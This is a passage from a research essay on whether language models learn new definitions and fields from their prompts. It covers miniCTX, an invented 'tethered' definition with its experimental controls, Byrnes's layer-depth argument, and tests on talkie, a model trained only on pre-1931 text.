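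Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024), in *miniCTX*, separated the contribution of definitions from that of lemmas. They collected 762 theorems from Lean projects and textbooks whose proofs depend on earlier material in the same file or project. To limit contamination, they favoured recent projects and recent additions to older ones. This matters because they found full solutions on GitHub for at least 84 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. With eight attempts, GPT-4o proved 11.7% of the theorems from the statement alone and 27.1% when the prompt also included the preceding part of the file.

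For one file, about the entropy of random variables, Hu and colleagues added each kind of material in turn. They also tested a small model with 1.3 billion weights that they had trained to use the contents of files.

| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem only | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| Imports and other setup | 2.4% | 25.9% |
| Setup and definitions | 9.4% | 24.7% |
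| Setup, definitions and statements of lemmas | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| The same with the lemmas' proofs | 34.1% | 32.9% |

Definitions alone barely changed GPT-4o's score, and nearly all of its improvement came from lemmas and their proofs. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 85 theorems, so small differences could be chance, but the rise from 9.4% to 34.1% is too large to be. This result is consistent with the explanation that models do worse on Tao's version largely because they lose the lemmas. But entropy is a familiar concept too, so GPT-4o may not have needed its definition.

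Worked proofs help because the model learns from the prompt, but this learning is often simple. In one case, the file contained a proof that an open interval does not contain its left endpoint, and the small model proved the same for the right endpoint by copying the proof and changing "left" to "right". This resembles translating a sentence by adapting a similar one in a grammar book. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) shows that the proofs need not come from people. Putting a model's own verified theorems and proofs back into its prompt improved its later success.

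A model can sometimes produce a verified proof without using the content of a new definition. Another model trained by Hu and colleagues had access only to the current goal, not the file. When a goal contained "uIoo", a newly defined kind of interval, the model wrote "simp [uIoo, h]". This command makes Lean look up the definition, substitute it and simplify, so the model only had to have learned that new names usually need unfolding. On theorems that depended on new definitions but not on new lemmas, this model did about as well as the one with access to the file.

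Disabling such commands makes the test harder to pass this way. On a textbook designed for manual proofs, turning off the more powerful tactics lowered the file-reading model's success rate from 41.2% to 27.5%.

### Known facts and new theorems

More information in the prompt does not always help. In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (September 2026), Nabi, Vogl and Nabi built a graph of 364 theorems and definitions from Mathlib, with labelled links such as "generalizes" and "analogous to". They gave five models relevant parts of the graph, search results from Mathlib, both or neither, and tested them on 488 competition problems. None of these additions raised any model's score by more than 3 percentage points, while training on Lean proofs raised scores by 33 to 38 points. For example, Qwen3-8B solved 6.8% of the problems without added context, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B,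 the same model after Lean training, solved 42.0%.

This does not conflict with the large gains from context in real projects. Mathlib's contents were probably already in the models' training data, so repeating them in the prompt adds little, but a model can get a novel definition only from the prompt. The study is more useful as a warning about proof scores, because a general model could learn a definition perfectly and still fail by writing poor Lean.

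AI systems also contributed to new mathematical results in 2026. Nabi and colleagues cite several papers on this work. One is about the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Another is about when the tangent of arctan 1 + arctan 2 + … + arctan n is a whole number. These results are good evidence that AI systems can help find proofs that nobody had written before.

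Solutions to open problems are much weaker evidence about learning definitions. Mathematicians usually state open problems in established terms, such as points, distances and tangents, which appear throughout the training data, as do earlier attempts on famous problems. A system may introduce a new concept in a long proof, but then it has written the definition rather than learned it from a prompt. The strongest systems have also had post-training, so their results are poor evidence about next-token prediction.

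### An invented definition

A better test would use a definition whose consequences are easy to check but differ from those of any familiar concept nearby. For example, call a finite set of positive integers "tethered" if every member a except the least has a smaller member b such that a − b divides a. Three consequences follow quickly:

- Every set {1, 2, …, n} is tethered. For any a above 1, take b = a − 1. The difference is 1, which divides a.
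- Multiplying every member of a tethered set by k gives another tethered set. The difference becomes k(a − b), which divides ka whenever a − b divides a.
- The set {2, 5} is not tethered, because 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 does not divide 5.

Replacing "a − b divides a" with "a − b is prime" reverses all three verdicts. Every set {1, 2, …, n} with n ≥ 2 now fails, because 2 has only 1 below it and their difference, 1, is not prime. Multiplication no longer preserves the property, since {2, 4} passes but doubling it gives {4, 8}, whose difference, 4, is not prime. {2, 5} now passes, because 3 is prime. A model that gives the same answers under both definitions will get exactly three of the six verdicts right, whatever those answers are.

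A model could get all three of these claims right even if it replaced the first definition with a more familiar idea, that every member except the least has a smaller member that divides it. Testing the model on two more sets, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, would reveal the substitution, much as Carla's spoon does for "drosk".

| Claim | a − b divides a | a − b is prime | Familiar substitute: b divides a |
|---|---|---|---|
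| Every {1, 2, …, n} is tethered | true | false | true |
| Multiplication preserves tethering | true | false | true |
| {2, 5} is tethered | false | true | false |
| {2, 3} is tethered | true | false | false |
| {1, 3} is tethered | false | true | true |

The experimenter should also ask for a proof of a less immediate claim, such as that each member of a tethered set after the first is at most twice the member before it. To prove this, let d = a − b. Since d divides a, it also divides b, which equals a − d. So d is at most b, and a = b + d is at most 2b. The member just before a is at least as large as b, so a is also at most twice that member. The claim fails for {2, 5} under the prime definition and for {1, 3} under the familiar substitute, so a valid proof has to use the exact definition.

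General claims like this one suit Lean better than claims about particular sets, because for a set like {2, 5}, a single command could make Lean test the only possible pair. The experimenter can ask about particular sets in ordinary English and use Lean, with its most powerful tactics disabled, for the general proofs.

Nobody can be certain that the definition is new. Competition problems often concern differences that divide members of a set, so searching the training data for the word "tethered" could miss the same definition under another name. Generating hundreds of definitions by combining simple relations at random, and keeping those for which a small change reverses many verdicts, would be safer. Once the experimenters publish an item, later models may train on it, so each new round of tests would need new definitions.

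### Controls on the definition

The first control replaces the definition of "tethered" with an irrelevant definition of similar length. The word then has no fixed meaning for sets, so a model should do no better than chance on the verdicts. If it does better, the wording of the questions reveals the answers. The replacement should be of similar length because extra text alone can change scores. In the study by Nabi and colleagues, adding information from the graph reduced the number of problems Qwen3-32B solved from 62 to 48.

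Changing a definition tests whether the model follows what the definition says. O'Brien and colleagues did this for arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication or by reversing the digits of every number. Without the rule or any examples, GPT-5 answered 19.8% of the questions correctly, about as often as ordinary arithmetic happened to give the right answer. With the rule but no examples, it answered 83.7% correctly. It had therefore used the rule, but models in the study also tended to return to standard mathematics. An invented property like "tethered" has no standard mathematical meaning for a model to return to.

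A third control replaces "tethered" with a nonsense word throughout. A model that uses the definition should give the same answers, while one that relies on associations with the word may not. In experiments on computer code, for example, *When Names Disappear* (2025) found signs that variable names act as cues for memorised code. This effect fell sharply, often to zero, when the experimenters obscured the names.

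However, renaming leaves most of a text intact. *ALIAS* (2026) replaced every user-defined name in software specifications, and the new versions still had a median similarity of 0.81 to the originals. A model could recognise a memorised problem from its structure alone, even if "tethered" were renamed. Reversing the verdicts would make the memorised answers wrong.

The renaming also has to be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes replacing a name the same way everywhere, which preserves a program's structure, from choosing a random replacement for each occurrence, which breaks the links between the program's parts. Random replacement would be a useful check here too. If the definition introduces a "plosk" set and the question is about a "drenty" one, the success rate should fall to what it is when no definition is given.

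The fourth control adds two definitions that build on the first. A "mooring" of a set is a tethered set that contains it and has the same least member. The "slack" of a set is the smallest number of members one must add to it to get one of its moorings. To find the slack, a model has to apply three definitions in order.

| Question | a − b divides a | a − b is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Does every non-empty finite set have a mooring? | yes, by adding all the integers in between | no, since {1, 2} has none |
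| What is the slack of {2, 5}? | 1, by adding 4 | 0 |
| What is the slack of {1, 5}? | 2, by adding 2 and 4 | 1, by adding 3 |

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can use a definition in cases close to it and whether it can transfer the definition to cases with a new structure. The stacked questions test transfer, but they also require more steps, which could cause failures even in a model that has learned every definition. To check for this, the experimenter could write a matching set of questions that use familiar terms and take the same number of steps, and a version of the stacked questions that supplies useful lemmas. A model that does well on both but badly on the original stacked questions probably has trouble with the definitions.

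### Measuring a base model

All the models in Tao's benchmark had post-training, and a base model is harder to test. It may not treat the prompt as a request for a proof, and it may be too weak to finish one. An experimenter can avoid both problems by writing the proof for it, in the style of a textbook, and measuring how well the model predicts each token. The benefit of the definition, in bits, is

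log₂ p(proof | definition, claim) − log₂ p(proof | claim)

This is how much the total log loss on the proof falls when the definition is added to the prompt. Measuring loss only on the proof's tokens also avoids a problem with average loss, which hardly changes when a model learns to use a definition.

A fall in loss is not enough evidence by itself, because a definition that contains the word "divides" makes that word more likely later, and an induction head could produce this effect by copying. To control for this, the experimenter can put both "divides" and "prime" in both definitions. One would require that a − b divides a, whether or not a − b is prime, and the other that a − b is prime, whether or not it divides a. The proof can then read "The only smaller member is 2, and 5 − 2 = 3, so {2, 5} is", and the experimenter measures only the verdict that follows.

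Suppose a model gives "not tethered" a probability of 7/8 under the first definition and 1/4 under the second, and gives "tethered" the rest. Its loss on the correct verdicts is 0.19 bits under the first definition and 0.42 bits under the second, or 0.61 bits in total. If the experimenter swaps the definitions but keeps the verdicts, the losses are 2 bits and 3 bits, or 5 bits in total. Matching each verdict with its own definition therefore lowers the loss by 4.39 bits. If the model gave the same probabilities under both definitions, the difference would be zero, however much probability it gave to one verdict. The experimenter should check separately that the model correctly answers whether 3 is prime and whether it divides 5, since errors on either question would also reduce the difference.

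This measure can detect learning that is too limited to produce a complete proof. But predicting a verdict after someone else has chosen the relevant numbers is much easier than finding the argument. A good result would therefore show only that the definition influences the model's predictions in the right direction. Running the same test on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether post-training strengthened or weakened the ability.

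### What the accounts predict

The table compares task learning with two versions of the interpolation account. In one, the model blends stored passages. In the other, it substitutes the nearest known concept, which is also a form of task recognition.

| Condition | Blending stored passages | Substituting a known concept | Learning from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First definition | No consistent success | Right on the first three claims, wrong on {2, 3} and {1, 3} | Right on all five claims |
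| Second definition | Mostly the same answers as before | Answers fit whichever known concept is nearest | All five answers reverse |
| Definition absent | Little change | Close to chance | Close to chance |
| Consistent new name | Answers may change with the name | Little change | Little change |
| Stacked definitions | Fluent proofs with unreliable conclusions | Errors wherever no known concept fits | Success, with more errors as the steps increase |
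| Base model's loss on verdicts | Little benefit from the matching definition | Benefit only where the known concept gives the right verdict | Benefit on all the claims |

Real models may fall between these columns. A model might learn the exact definition but revert to a familiar concept halfway through a long proof. The pattern of errors would then be more informative than the overall score, especially if they were concentrated on {2, 3} and {1, 3}.

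| Result | What it would leave open |
|---|---|
| A post-trained model passes | Which stage of training produced the ability |
| A base model passes | Whether every good predictor must have the ability |
| A base model fails | Whether a better predictor would pass |
| A model gives correct verdicts but fails to prove the general claim | Whether it lacks the exact definition or skill in finding proofs |
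| A model passes with one definition but fails with three | Whether the definitions or the extra steps cause the failure |

As with "drosk", no result could distinguish task learning from recombining known operations, here subtraction, order and divisibility. The training data cover all three thoroughly, so the test also cannot show how a model would handle a definition built from concepts that are new to it. Testing that would require withholding a whole field from training.

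## Models that have never seen a whole field

A definition such as that of "tethered" takes one sentence and relies only on familiar ideas. A field has many concepts that depend on one another, and a newcomer meets many of them at once. A model might follow any single definition and still be unable to learn a field from its prompt. The direct test would be to train a model on text that excludes a field, then put a textbook on that field in its prompt. Nobody seems to have done this, so the debate relies on thought experiments and on models trained only on old books.

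### Removing angular momentum or linear algebra

One proposal is to remove angular momentum from the training text but keep everything else about momentum and rotation. The experimenter would then give the model some examples and time to think before asking it about angular momentum. The proposal contrasts this concept with a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave", which a model could pick up from two lists of objects without learning anything new about the world.

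Angular momentum is easy to define. For a ball circling on a string, it is the ball's mass times its speed times its distance from the centre. It stays constant if the only force on the ball points towards the centre. Suppose a ball circles at 2 metres per second on a one-metre string, and someone slowly pulls the string through a hole in the table until half a metre is left. The distance halves, so the speed doubles to 4 metres per second. A model without the concept might predict that the speed stays at 2, by applying the rule that a string's pull does not change the speed of a ball moving in a circle. Like the definition of "drosk", the definition of angular momentum combines familiar quantities, but it has far more consequences.

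In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described a more demanding test. Someone would train a model on data without linear algebra or anything that builds on it, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. The model would have to answer tricky questions the books do not answer directly, and develop the ideas further. Byrnes firmly predicts it would fail.

Filtering linear algebra out of the training text would be difficult, because it is part of statistics, engineering, computer graphics and quantum physics. Removing all of it would also remove much of the model's other mathematics, so if the model failed to learn linear algebra from a textbook in the prompt, the cause might be general weakness. To check for this, the experimenter could train a second model with an equal amount of unrelated technical text removed instead, then give both models a textbook on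 a subject neither has seen.

### Why Byrnes expects failure

Byrnes's argument has five steps:

1. The concepts of linear algebra explain one another. A typical sentence in a textbook connects one unfamiliar idea, such as a matrix, to another, such as a row operation, so it means little to a reader who knows neither.
2. A reader has to learn some concepts before others. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without some grasp of matrix multiplication.
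3. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads, so nothing it works out changes how it processes the next sentence in the way that learning changes a person's brain.
4. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. At the 72nd token, layer 4 can use what layer 3 computed at the 12th token, but not what layer 7 computed there. This limits how many steps can build on one another in a forward pass, the computation that produces one token.
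5. Writing notes does not remove the limit. The notes become more text in the prompt, and the model has to make sense of them within the next forward pass. They are at best an improved textbook, and Byrnes doubts that any textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

A human student, by contrast, changes as she studies, and after some weeks she finds the same page easy to read. Byrnes argues that sending her finished notes back to her earlier self would not help much, because her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the concepts.

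He also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data and that models do worse on unusual private code. Neither fact is strong evidence for his view. Stored knowledge would be valuable even to a model that learned very well from prompts, and private code is often long and badly documented.

### How much the layer limit rules out

Byrnes is right about the limit within a single forward pass. In a model with 40 layers, at most 40 layers of computation separate the prompt from the next token, however long the prompt is. One reply to Byrnes points out that each step of gradient descent starts from the result of the last, so a transformer with D layers can imitate at most about D steps in one pass. This also limits the implicit finetuning that Dai and colleagues proposed, which could reproduce a short course of training but not a million updates.

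The limit may or may not prevent a model from learning linear algebra, depending on how many layers each concept needs. Some of the concepts are close to ordinary arithmetic. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the pair (1, 1), one multiplies each row's entries by the matching entries of the pair and adds the products. Both rows give 3, so the result is (3, 3). An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, that multiplication by the matrix only scales. The pair (1, 1) is an eigenvector of this matrix because the result is 3 times the original pair. The pair (1, 0) is not, because the result is (2, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0).

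The longest chain of definitions in an introductory course probably has a few dozen links at most. A model with 40 layers could follow 40 links if each took one layer, but only four if each took ten. Nobody has measured how many layers a link takes in a field that a model has never seen, so the layer limit alone does not justify Byrnes's confidence.

Another reply is that stored activations can substitute for updated weights. A transformer keeps some of each layer's results for the textbook in a key-value cache, so it does not recompute them when it generates a new token. When layer 20 processes the new token, it can use what layer 19 computed about the textbook. This is a reasonable answer to the third step, since cached activations do change how the model processes later text.

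This does not answer the fourth step, because the cache saves time but adds no depth. Recomputing everything would produce the same numbers. The lowest layers still have access to only words that have barely been processed, so a concept from the prompt becomes available only partway up the network, while the weights can supply a familiar concept from the first layers. This is a real disadvantage for anything learned from a prompt, although it is a matter of degree.

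### What written notes can add

Generated tokens add depth, because the model feeds a result from its last layer back into its first. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of notes can perform up to 40,000 layers of computation in sequence. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any calculation this way, but he objects that it would not understand its own notes.

That objection is strongest when the notes use the new concepts, and much weaker when they restate a problem in familiar terms. To check whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector, a model can write down the rule for multiplication, the result (3, 3), and then the comparison with (1, 1). Each line requires only arithmetic and the line before it, so the model can write the next useful token without grasping all of linear algebra in a single pass.

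But restating everything in familiar terms can take a great deal of text. Suppose each concept's definition mentions the previous concept twice. Writing out the tenth concept in full then takes 1,024 copies of the starting concept, and the twentieth takes more than a million. A model can avoid most of this expansion by writing out only the parts it needs, but it has to know which parts those are. A mathematician who could think about eigenvectors only as long lists of multiplications would rarely see which theorem to try next.

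Notes also carry information slowly, because each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds at most 15 bits, while the activations that produced it consist of thousands of numbers. Anything the model understood but did not put into words can reach later layers only through the cache, with the limits described above. Byrnes's fifth step is therefore a good argument that learning a field through notes would be inefficient, but it does not show that such learning would be impossible.

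Earlier results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 had to combine several unfamiliar rules to do well on the linguistics olympiad, but it had presumably read many other grammars, so the field was not new to it. Performance on Tao's exercises fell as the number of unfamiliar definitions increased, as Byrnes would expect, but the missing lemmas could also explain the decline.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning could teach models to take better notes. Training could reward explanations that suit the model's own early layers, and teach it to detect when an explanation has not worked and try another. This is plausible because such training rewards correct answers whatever form the notes take. The person who made this reply conceded that the process might be messy and very inefficient, and was unsure whether next-token prediction would produce the ability at all. If it would not, models may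 still learn whole fields from their prompts one day, but as a result of post-training.

### Imitation and architecture

Byrnes also claims more broadly that imitating a learner cannot teach a model to keep learning. Next-token prediction is a form of imitation, since it trains a model to reproduce what people wrote. His example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict the program's moves from recordings of the whole learning process, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the kinds of play it has seen, but not to keep improving as the original program would.

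Byrnes allows that an ideal imitator would keep improving, because its hypotheses would include every computer program and therefore the learning program itself. A real transformer's hypotheses include only what its frozen weights and layers can compute, and inference cannot leave its hypothesis space. In his argument, the limit therefore comes from the architecture rather than from imitation itself. A transformer trained entirely by reinforcement learning would have the same number of layers and the same limit. A network that passed a large memory from each step to the next could escape the limit even if it learned only by prediction, although Byrnes doubts that training would find such a solution in practice.

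One participant in the discussion reported a small experiment of this kind. A recurrent network was trained to imitate a program that chooses among slot machines over 50 rounds, and the network kept learning up to round 100. The task requires little more than keeping a tally for each machine, so the experiment shows only that very simple learning can continue beyond the number of rounds used in training.

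A better test would end the training recordings before the original program masters the game. If the imitator then plays better than in any recorded game by finding strategies that the recordings lack, it has learned something about how to learn. If the recordings include the program's later, better play, an imitator that improves faster than the program may have learned only the game.

A second reason to doubt imitation is that text contains few examples of anyone learning a field, because people usually publish the finished proof and not the weeks of confusion before it. Byrnes doesn't rely on this point, since he thinks the model would fail just as badly if its prompt included the working notes of the mathematicians who invented linear algebra.

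With suitable data, next-token prediction rewards learning something new from every text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a model entirely on sequences from synthetic languages, with a different language for each sequence. Each sequence is generated by a small program with random connections, equations and noise. The program is never reused, so the model can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far. This is evidence against the view that the training objective is the problem, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's argument about depth. All the languages come from one family of programs, and learning one of them is unlike learning a textbook in which each chapter depends on the last.

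### Python for a model from 1930

The closest real experiment uses a model whose training text ends before computers existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

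They tested pairs of old-text and web-text models of various sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The prompts contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and its score (pass@100) was the share of problems it solved at least once.

The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to functions in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. Asked to write the decoding function, talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

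Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, but with 100 attempts a model could make the right one-character change by luck. A harder version would use a code that multiplies each letter's position by 5 and keeps the remainder after division by 26. Decoding it requires multiplying by 21, because 5 × 21 = 105, which is one more than a multiple of 26. Changing a single sign would not work, so a correct answer would be much better evidence that the model understood what decoding requires.

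In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) concludes that talkie can't really learn Python, whereas a clever person from the 1930s could learn it without any trouble. He adds that the tests only scratch the surface. The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect. A person would probably have a textbook, several weeks, and a computer that reported errors, while talkie had only a few example functions. The experiment did not test whether the model could learn from an explanation.

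Sloan also asked talkie about a discovery. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits can represent the logic of George Boole, an idea that became a foundation of computing. When Sloan asked whether there might be a correspondence between the two, talkie answered, "I think not." Sloan calls this an unfair test because the model had no training in extended reasoning. The test is also flawed because most educated people in 1930 would have given the same answer, so a model that predicts writers of the period well should give it too. A model might also be able to learn an idea from a textbook without being able to invent it.

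### The limits of old text

Even the first chapters of a textbook would not fit in talkie's prompt. The model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf* lists a context window of 2,048 tokens. A 400-page textbook with 500 tokens per page is nearly 100 times as long.

The model is also weak by current standards. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained on old text with two modern ones on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

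| Base model | Dates of training text | Weights | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

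On these tests, talkie is only a little better than the largest GPT-2, which had a limited ability to pick up tasks from a prompt. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that assume knowledge from after 1930, the gap between talkie and its modern twin shrank by about half. They also found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. So a failure on Python could be due to noisy text and too little training, as well as the absence of computing from that text.

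Requiring a written answer can also hide what a base model has learned. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. When it scored models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, talkie's base version came first in every category, probably in part because it is familiar with period style. When the models had to write their own answers, the same version scored 20.3 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A test of whether talkie had learned Python should therefore also measure how much the examples raise the probability of a correct program, as the loss on verdicts would for "tethered".

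Leakage creates the opposite problem, because a model can seem to have learned something new that was already in its training data. Levine and colleagues call models trained on old text "contamination-free by construction", but their own results show that this depends on the filtering. They found that an earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Such facts can come from modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or from documents with the wrong date. Leakage can't explain why talkie did badly at Python, but it would make a later success harder to interpret.

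TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues, has stricter controls. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from its 54 billion tokens of text, and built its vocabulary from the old text alone. For post-training, they accepted only responses made of words from a historical passage and a short list of function words. Talkie's post-training used modern Claude models to judge its answers and hold conversations with it, so Talkie's base version is better for tests of learning than its post-trained version.

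To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues measured how well models predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The models trained on old text did worse on events after their cutoff dates, while a modern Llama model's performance varied comparatively little with the date of the event. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work for events. It is weaker evidence for concepts, because a modern footnote could explain a mathematical idea without mentioning any event.

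A cutoff date is also an imprecise way to withhold a field. Mathematicians were using matrices in the nineteenth century, so both talkie and TypewriterLM may have read about linear algebra. Excluding it would require a much earlier cutoff, which would leave less text and probably produce a weaker model. TypewriterLM's context window of 8,192 tokens is four times as long as talkie's, but still far too short for a textbook. Old-text models are better suited to fields that developed after their cutoff, such as computing, if the experimenters can fit a short course into the prompt.

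A stronger model would make such a test more informative. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a GPT-3-level model and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. No larger successor seems to have appeared by early October, and *Chronologic*, published in September, still used the 13-billion-parameter version.

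### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

If Byrnes is right, a model should learn more from material when training puts it into the weights than when the same material is in the prompt. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Connecting the Dots*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on statements of the distances from a code-named city to various known cities. They then asked the model which city the code name referred to, and it could answer Paris.

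No single statement contains the answer. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, two usually leave two possible points, and a third usually rules one out. The model therefore had to combine facts from separate training texts, which it did without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models learned from individual coin tosses whether a coin was biased, or learned a function from input-output pairs and could then define it. Fine-tuning generally worked better than putting the same data in the prompt, though it was unreliable too, especially for smaller models and more complex structures.

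This result supports Byrnes's view that changes to the weights can do some things better than activations can. Fine-tuning makes many updates in sequence, each building on the last, while a model that reads the data in its prompt and answers at once is limited to the sequential steps its layers provide. But the models already knew about Paris, biased coins and simple functions, so they were identifying familiar things rather than learning a new field. Both models were also post-trained and are now old. A test of the reply about generated tokens would let the model with the data in its prompt reason at length before answering.

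The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* observes that large models can often learn a new task from a prompt, but that no general method exists for retaining that knowledge beyond the prompt. It discusses context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a text in its prompt as it makes with the text. If this worked for a textbook, the model could use the new concepts starting in its lowest layers, and the depth limit would matter much less. But gradient descent would have done part of the learning, so success would not show that a model can learn a field from its prompt alone.

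An experimenter could use a model trained on old text to compare learning from the prompt with learning through training. One copy would have a short course on computing in its prompt and room to write notes. Another would be trained on the same course, reworded many times, and would answer without the course in its prompt. Both would answer questions that depend on one new concept, then three, then ten. If Byrnes's argument is right, the copy with the course in its prompt will fall further behind as the number of concepts grows, even with unlimited notes. If the replies are right, notes will close much of the gap, particularly after reinforcement learning. If both copies fail the one-concept questions, the model is too weak to test either prediction.
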